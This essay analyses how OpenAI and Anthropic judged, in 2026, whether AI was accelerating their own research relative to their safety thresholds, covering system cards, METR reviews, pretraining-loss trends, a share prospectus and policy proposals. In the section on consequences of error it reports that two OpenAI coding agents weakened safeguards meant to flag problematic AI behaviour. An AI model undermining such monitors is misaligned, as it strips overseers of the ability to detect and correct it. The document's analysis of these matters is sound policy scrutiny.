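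The 2024 baseline also captures gains that accumulate across models. A researcher who already works with last year's agents may gain little from this year's, so comparing each model only with its predecessor could make every step look modest. The intern definition has no baseline because it concerns what a system can do, regardless of what researchers could do before.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is closer to the danger thresholds. The framework's Critical level is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's planned researcher would work under human supervision and need not be superhuman, so it might fall short of Critical. It would very likely reach High, unless it were too expensive for most researchers to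 use. Anyone who expects OpenAI to meet its target should therefore expect a High rating by early 2028. But readers can't tell from "strong progress" how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed.

### What the safety tests measured

The debugging test contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. OpenAI chose debugging as a possible early sign of research ability because it often requires searching through a lot of information but seldom requires building anything new. If debugging is an early sign, a model that falls short on it probably also falls short on harder parts of research.

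A score of 78.05 percent is equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. The self-improvement section of the card gives no number for the indicative threshold, so its readers can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by nine. Luck can also noticeably affect a score based on so few bugs. If the 41 bugs were a random sample of those researchers encounter, a 95 percent interval for Astra's true success rate would run from about 63 to 88 percent.

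OpenAI used four other tests, and each isolates one part of the work:

- writing and speeding up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor
- improving an existing open-source model in five hours, with one processor and internet access
- solving 72 machine-learning competition problems

The score on the small-model test is the fraction of the original training time that the agent eliminates. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't show that an agent can run training at the largest scale.

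OpenAI had replaced its older self-improvement tests in July. Models were nearing the maximum score on one, and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which introduced the new tests, rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models High in self-improvement, although OpenAI treated all three as High in hacking and biology. Astra then reached Critical in hacking. Its debugging score stayed below the High indicator for self-improvement, but one low score does not determine a rating.

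These tests are sensible measures of research skill, but the High definition concerns the benefit to every researcher in the company, which they don't measure. A model could fail to fix nine difficult bugs and still save everyone several hours a day, or it could fix all 41 but be so slow and expensive that few people used it.

### The evidence for the intern

The September announcement provided the kind of evidence those tests lacked, because it covered the whole research organisation. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. OpenAI counted eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, so this was nearly 25 hours of running time per day of human work, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human staff's total working time.

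Running time is a poor guide to output, because an agent that pursues a mistaken idea for eight hours has still completed an agent-workday. Spending is a poor guide too. It had reached more than \$600 a day for the median researcher, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

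Those interventions are consistent with the announcement, since an intern works "under human direction". They matter for the definition of High because an assistant that regularly needs human help takes up some of the time it saves.

OpenAI also had indirect signs that agents were useful. Researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because it preferred to spend the time on other improvements. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. However, OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

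OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these measures suggested, because the tasks that agents couldn't do would take up a growing share of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. People set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. That is a fair reason for caution, but it applies equally to the safety rating, because OpenAI also wrote the High definition, built the debugging test and chose the threshold that Astra missed.

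### From March to November

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report with better evidence on unaided work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose as follows:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
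| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. But agents working alone still failed more often than they succeeded, and the intern definition includes tasks of several days. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by about a quarter. If that pattern continued, agents would complete roughly 20 percent of tasks lasting two to four working days without help. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on only two groups of tasks. The definition also allows a little human direction, which would raise the success rate.

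OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. This effect could be large because success rates differ widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If a researcher switched from assigning equal numbers of both to assigning four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise from 52 to 68 percent with no change in the agents. Researchers might instead have started delegating harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

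The November report also included a survey that comes close to the High definition. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power.

If a team of ten would rather lose four members than its agents, the remaining six with agents must be worth at least as much as all ten without them. The agents therefore add about two-thirds of a colleague per person. If the framework's mid-career assistant is as productive as an average colleague, High would correspond to giving up 50 percent of the staff, because five people with five such assistants would equal ten people. If the assistant is only two-thirds as productive, 40 percent would be enough to correspond to High.

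This calculation can't establish a rating. People may misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a smaller team would have more computing power per person. The result also depends on what the researchers imagined using instead. If they imagined going back to the agents of a year earlier, their answers leave out the gains made between 2024 and that point, and the total benefit is larger. But the survey suggests that by autumn the effect on OpenAI was close enough to the High definition that the details of measurement would determine whether it qualified.

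Other November figures support a more cautious view. The median researcher's daily use of agents had risen to \$2,400 at list prices, but part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

### The break in pretraining loss

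If AI agents are speeding up research at OpenAI, its models should eventually improve faster too. On 22 November OpenAI published a record that might show this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released measurements of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of $N$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, the loss is

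$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that is seldom surprised has a low loss. Researchers also call this measure log-perplexity.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for the evaluator METR, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5 that were all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

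The timing makes it unlikely that agents started the acceleration. In early 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using agents only modestly, and until June agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Models released around February must have depended mostly on earlier research by humans. Agents could have contributed more to the models released in the autumn.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit before. The writer, who posts under the name gw, doesn't claim that this is certainly right but considers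 it the hypothesis that others have to beat. The explanations make different predictions for 2027. A one-off recovery should fade once OpenAI has used up its stock of ideas, while an acceleration driven by AI agents should continue or get stronger.

The measurements may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

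Even an accurate record of pretraining loss would leave out much of AI progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he considers loss an excellent research tool.

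The break in the loss trend is also missing from two broader measures of capability, Epoch's index and a similar one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's attempt to explain the difference. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, which a test of next-token prediction would miss. This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note proposing it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

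The loss record is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had reached High by November, but better evidence that a forecast based on the slow trend of 2022 to 2025 would underestimate progress. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If Pachocki is right, OpenAI could cross its own danger threshold well before March 2028.

### Different events or different standards

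OpenAI's defenders can point out that its September statements do not contradict each other. A system can handle well-defined tasks under supervision without being as useful to every researcher as an experienced engineer. The success rates, a third on day-long tasks done unaided and a quarter on tasks in one important kind of coding, fit this description well. Few companies would call a colleague with those rates a strong mid-career engineer.

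OpenAI also warned about the trend. In a companion post on the same day as the intern announcement, Pachocki argued that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue their developers' intended goals) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he also called for mandatory safety rules. The Next Web observed that OpenAI had made its case for slowing down at the same time as it presented evidence of its own acceleration. In the announcement itself, OpenAI stated that it did not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the law should require developers to track their progress towards it in public. The hypothetical company's witness opposed this kind of reporting rule.

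Pachocki published the loss record for a similar purpose, although it showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Kaplan describes the proposal behind it, in which laboratories would agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In these cases OpenAI treated the same trend as both an achievement and a danger.

The critic's better argument is about the evidence OpenAI chose for each claim. The High definition concerns the effect on the whole organisation, and OpenAI had organisation-wide data. It used those data to support the intern announcement, but the self-improvement section of Astra's card, published three days earlier, relied on five benchmarks. The debugging test measures almost exactly what the intern definition describes, since its tasks are well defined and took researchers hours to days. A 78 percent success rate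 on such tasks would strongly support calling Astra a research intern. In the card, OpenAI emphasised that the model solved only a subset of the difficult tasks, although it did not require the intern to solve all of them.

OpenAI could reply that a formal rating needs repeatable tests and that figures such as running time are too crude. That is a good reason not to base a rating on agent-workdays alone. It is a weaker reason to leave organisation-wide evidence out of that section, because the framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to judge all the evidence together, and benchmarks are indirect too.

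The consequences of error don't clearly justify a stricter standard for the rating. A High rating in self-improvement mainly requires strong security against theft of the model, which Astra already needed because of its hacking and biological abilities. Those protections were in place anyway, so a false alarm would have burdened OpenAI little, and a miss would have done little harm to security. The rating mainly served to inform governments and the public that AI was speeding up AI research, and much of that information was in the intern announcement three days later.

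A miss could do more harm as agents do more of the research. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent does not have to match a mid-career engineer to weaken safeguards.

Under the published definitions, OpenAI described two different events and could have been right about both. It is unresolved whether OpenAI applied the same standard of evidence to them. Nothing in these documents shows that it deliberately kept the rating low, and a company that wanted to impress investors might have welcomed a higher one.

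### What OpenAI could disclose

The most useful information would be the indicative threshold for the debugging test, when OpenAI set it, and why. If OpenAI chose 90 percent before testing Astra, because experienced engineers score about that, the card's judgement would look fair. If it raised the threshold after seeing the scores, the critic would have much stronger grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI's definition of the intern contains no success rate, so an agent that completes one three-day task in ten and one that completes nine in ten could both qualify. A written criterion from autumn 2025 would show whether the company had judged its achievement by a fixed standard. OpenAI should publish that criterion, along with success rates for multi-day tasks and the time people spent specifying, correcting and checking the work.

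An experiment could test more directly whether OpenAI's agents meet the definition of High. OpenAI could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with its current agents, teams with only the tools available in 2024, and teams with the 2024 tools and an extra mid-career engineer for each researcher. If the teams with current agents made at least as much progress as those with extra engineers, the company would have reached High, regardless of the debugging score. If they made much less, the intern announcement would be consistent with a rating below High. The experiment would be expensive and would slow down some projects, but even a small version would be more relevant than another coding benchmark.

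OpenAI could also publish the probability it gives to reaching High by the end of 2027 and the probability it uses when planning for its automated researcher. OpenAI would need to explain a large gap between the two, because a supervised AI researcher that most of its staff could use would almost certainly meet the High definition.

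## Automated AI research in Anthropic's warnings, safety reports and share prospectus

OpenAI presented automated research as both a goal and a danger within a few days, while Anthropic did so over several months of 2026, for three audiences. In June it warned the public that AI might soon build its own successors. In its safety reports, it judged whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to warrant new precautions. In October it filed a share prospectus for potential investors, and over the next fifteen days it twice revised what it told them about this acceleration.

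### The June essay

In Anthropic's 4 June essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

They began with a public trend in the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling about every four. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. If the trend held, models would handle tasks of several days in 2026 and several weeks in 2027.

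The rest of their evidence came from inside the company.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May) |
| Code added per engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May) |
| How much faster Claude could make a small training program run | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April) |
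| How often Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) |

Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged many of the limits of this evidence. They called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and expected the true effect in the poll to be somewhat below fourfold. The test of next steps used 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, which made it easier for the models to suggest something better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The judge was another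 copy of Claude, and Claude also decided whether coding sessions had succeeded. The figures are better evidence that Claude could carry out research than that it could decide what to research.

The essay describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while people still choose its direction, or AI takes over completely. Favaro and Clark thought the first was unlikely and that the evidence pointed to the second, but they gave no probabilities. A month earlier, Clark had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

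Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and promised research into how developers could verify that their rivals had stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, which goes further than the essay does. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, the main effect would be that another developer took the lead. Developers give up far less by researching verification than by pausing, and much weaker evidence can therefore justify the research.

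### Disputes over the productivity figures

Some critics objected to the essay's timing. The Miami Herald pointed out that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, three days before publishing the essay. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in the essay along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The timing doesn't reveal much about motive, because a company about to sell shares has reasons both to exaggerate how fast its technology is improving and to avoid calling for a slowdown.

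The size of the productivity gain is more useful to argue about. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would put the speed-up nearer 1.5 times than four. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

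Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued instead that if each new line of code was as useful as the old ones, an eightfold increase in code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This held under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed. The weak point is the assumption that the new code was equally useful, because many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025.

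These estimates range from 1.5 to four. Anthropic could have accepted any of them without concluding that its research had reached a dangerous pace, because its safety threshold concerns something other than what they measure.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

The July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out two ways of reaching the threshold for automated research, both described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that capability improves as much in one year as it previously would have in two.

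Anthropic has to measure the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can reach the threshold by observing a doubling or by expecting one.

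Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling the output of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by $L$ multiplies the rate of discovery by only $\sqrt{L}$. If better methods accounted for a share $s$ of progress to begin with, the overall pace is multiplied by

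$$1 - s + s\sqrt{L}$$

Cotra estimates that discovery would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, which implies that $s$ is between a half and two-thirds. With this range, the disputed productivity figures can be converted into a pace of progress.

| Speed-up of researchers | Origin of the figure | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Redwood Research's estimate | About 1.1× |
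| 4× | Anthropic's poll in March | 1.5× to 1.7× |
| 12× | Informal reports from Anthropic staff in the autumn | 2.2× to 2.6× |

The model is crude, and it leaves out the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find, which would lower every figure in the last column. But it shows that Anthropic could, without contradicting itself, tell the public in June that its researchers were several times as productive and still judge that it had not reached the threshold, because the two claims concerned different quantities.

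### From February to November

Anthropic had more trouble defending the evidence behind its safety judgements. Its risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of employees who used its models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also said the report drew heavily on evidence that the public could not see. Such surveys can establish little. In one that Anthropic carried out for Claude Opus 4.6, the 16 respondents' estimates of their productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

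Benchmarks were also becoming less useful. According to a thread that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, Claude scored close to the maximum on all of the research tests in an earlier system card, and Anthropic offered little else to rule out a sudden acceleration.

In June Anthropic did act on the evidence of acceleration, by making Claude less helpful to people building frontier language models. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, cited Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement as the reason. Anthropic therefore restricted customers on evidence it did not yet consider strong enough to declare the threshold crossed. That can be reasonable, since a needless restriction on a few customers does limited harm. The harm to Anthropic was smaller still, and the company may even have benefited, because the restriction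 also hindered competitors. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

Zinner reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

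Both statements are accurate, but a reader told only that the figure was below two could easily have imagined 1.3. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers closest to the subject, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

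For a longer investigation, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

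If that interval describes the uncertainty correctly, there was roughly a 40 percent chance that the pace had at least doubled. A company that required 90 percent confidence to say it had crossed the threshold would have said it had not, while one that required 90 percent confidence to rule out a crossing would have said it had. Cotra read the same public findings and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

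The estimate also depends on the method. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR had more evidence that it considered informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it to avoid helping other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

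In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in the second revision of its prospectus, it told investors that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

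In making the determination, Anthropic clearly treated a capability forecast as sufficient for a safety decision. It had good reason to, because benchmark scores improve only after the research that raised them is finished, and a company that waited for the scores to prove a doubling would act late. But outsiders cannot easily check the decision, because METR could not publish forecasts of future models' performance. The prospectus does not identify the future models or give a date. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

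Crossing the threshold also required much less of Anthropic than a pause would have. Its plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, doing more security research, and systematically testing whether its models share its goals. A false alarm would waste some money and researchers' time, so it is reasonable to declare the threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast.

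### How securities law shapes a prospectus

Investors learned of the determination first, and American securities law helps explain why. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

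A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A 2 percent chance that a company will lose everything can therefore matter more to its shareholders than a 50 percent chance of a bad quarter.

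Separate rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, require companies to list the material factors that make their shares a risky purchase. The incentives favour a long list. Suppose an extra warning would put off a few buyers and cost the company \$1 million, while leaving it out would cost \$1 billion in damages if the danger became real. The threshold for including the warning is then

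$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000} \approx 0.1\%$$

A company could therefore warn of a danger that it considers very unlikely. Listing a risk says almost nothing about how probable it is, and anyone who quotes the warning as an admission that disaster is coming misunderstands the list's purpose. The SEC discourages generic warnings that could apply to any company, but a warning about AI escaping human control is hardly generic.

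Optimistic forecasts get less legal protection in an initial public offering than at other times. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbor. Anthropic still had reason to include detailed warnings with its optimistic forecasts, because courts have a similar doctrine under which specific warnings can prevent a forecast from being misleading. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

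Courts have also allowed lawsuits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. This may be why Anthropic kept changing one paragraph. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the same revision, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

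No public evidence shows whether lawyers, the METR reports of 5 November or new internal results prompted the last change. But a company that knew it had met the threshold and still wrote "may" would have risked being sued. A member of the public who doesn't own shares has no comparable claim if Anthropic leaves something out of a risk report. Securities law protects investors from losing money, but it doesn't require a prospectus to describe every harm to other people. In this respect, its standard for what is important enough to disclose resembles the private threshold of a company that counts only its own losses.

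### Extraordinary warnings or understated ones

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus some of the most extreme in the history of public offerings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the statement that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages about risks in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own filing.

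Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical difficulty. On this reading, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and played the danger down "quite a lot".

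The two sides were making different comparisons. A warning about human extinction is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, but it can seem mild compared with what Anthropic's own people have said elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) mentions an Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI could kill humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. That was his own estimate, not the company's. Still, an investor who read it would probably take the risk more seriously than one who read only that AI "could" pose such a risk.

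The wording gives Mowshowitz some support. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that flaws might compound from one generation of models to the next "until we lose control of them". In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude did more of its work, in ways that people might find hard to understand and control. But Ortutay also quotes a blunter warning from Anthropic that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Page counts don't resolve the question, because many of the 93 pages concern familiar business problems such as keeping important staff.

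A vague warning in one place and a personal estimate in another do not establish a contradiction. A more direct test would be to ask Anthropic for a specific probability, such as the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, and compare it with Clark's figure. Even then, Clark might be more confident than the rest of the company.

### What the spending reveals

Anthropic has promised to spend about \$895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, as Rijo reports from the November revision. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. A critic might conclude that the company must be very confident in its forecast, because spending can seem a better guide to belief than warnings,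 which are easy to make.

The spending alone doesn't support that conclusion. The hypothetical company would have signed its lease for computing capacity at any probability above 20 percent, so an outsider could not have inferred from the lease whether it believed the probability was 30 percent or 90 percent. A purchase shows only that the buyer's estimate was above the threshold that made buying worthwhile. If failing to automate research would mean losing to rivals, underinvesting could do enormous damage, so that threshold could be very low.

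For Anthropic it might be zero, because customers use the same machines. Spread evenly over 20 years, \$895.4 billion is about \$45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was \$17.0 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier. That is \$68 billion at an annual rate. The payments may be concentrated in the early years, and the company has other expenses. But Anthropic could justify much of the spending by forecasting that ordinary demand for Claude would hold up, without any belief in automated research.

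Anthropic's short-term purchases are ambiguous in another way, because outsiders can't tell from the spending alone why it made them. In the third quarter it used \$5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than long-term ones and helped move Anthropic from an operating profit of \$974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of \$567 million. It may have underestimated demand and had to buy in a hurry, or it may have accepted the higher price to avoid committing itself too early, which would suggest doubt about the forecast.

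The share sale is no clearer. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at \$83 on 18 November, which would raise about \$79 billion before expenses. The buyers knew that Anthropic expected AI to double the pace of its research. Some may have paid more for that reason and others may have demanded a discount for the danger, and the price combines both effects.

To judge Anthropic's confidence from its spending, an outsider would need to find a purchase that makes sense only if AI takes over most research. One example would be computing capacity reserved for AI researchers that customers could not use, especially if the contract were expensive to cancel. The size of the commitment would then put a lower limit on the probability Anthropic assigns to that outcome. Until such a purchase is found, the determination of 10 November is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than its computing bill, because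 the determination at least identifies the event the company expects.

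## Mild and strict policies argued from the same scaling forecast

Anthropic also bases its advice to governments on its forecast of rapid progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the forecast to support measures as mild as disclosure rules and as strict as limits on the pace of AI development.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues from scaling laws, which he says predict an exponential rise in general cognitive ability as computing power grows. He writes that more than a decade of evidence supports them. If they hold for "only a year or two longer", he thinks powerful AI is likely, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

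This forecast is less precise than it sounds. Standard scaling laws predict a model's loss, and models with about the same loss can differ widely in ability, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did. Amodei also gives no probability that the laws will hold. Readers can compare the kinds of evidence he wants for different policies, but they can't check whether he would consider a 40 percent chance of powerful AI enough to justify one policy but not another.

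### What each policy has to wait for

Amodei puts no figures on the costs of error either, but his reasons imply something about them.

| Policy | Evidence he asks for | His reason | Implied cost of a false alarm | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency laws | The forecast | Disclosures would show lawmakers what to regulate later | Some paperwork | Lawmakers have little to go on when dangers appear |
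| Export controls on chips | The forecast | AI may become the main source of military and economic power | Not discussed | Autocracies gain a decisive advantage |
| Mandatory testing and a power to block models | Risks that are "clearly here" | Earlier rules would probably have missed the real dangers | Pointless requirements that are hard to repeal | Large numbers of deaths |
| Stricter measures | Models that threaten humanity as well as public safety | Nobody can yet aim such measures well | Badly aimed restrictions | A threat to humanity |
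| Faster drug approval | The forecast for planning, then proof that each new method works | A process that takes seven or eight years could jam | Wasted planning, or unsafe drugs if agencies relax too far | Patients wait longer for effective treatments |

Transparency laws are the easiest to justify. They do little harm if the forecast is wrong, so a modest probability that it is right is enough to justify them, and they produce evidence for later decisions. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

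Amodei's reason for delaying mandatory testing doesn't depend on doubting the forecast. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. In the company's experience with its own safety framework, he says, a fixed list of requirements for future models could lead staff to spend 95 percent of their compliance effort on things that hardly mattered. Such a list would be harder to change in a law than in a company's framework.

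The more someone doubts that tests work, the more confident in the forecast they need to be to justify requiring them. If lawmakers had only a one-in-four chance of choosing the right tests, the invented testing rule would at best break even, no matter how certain the forecast was. Someone could therefore be confident that dangerous AI was coming and still reasonably oppose an early testing law.

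That is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into law, but a much weaker one against creating an agency that can revise its tests. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's own model for AI regulation, is such an agency.

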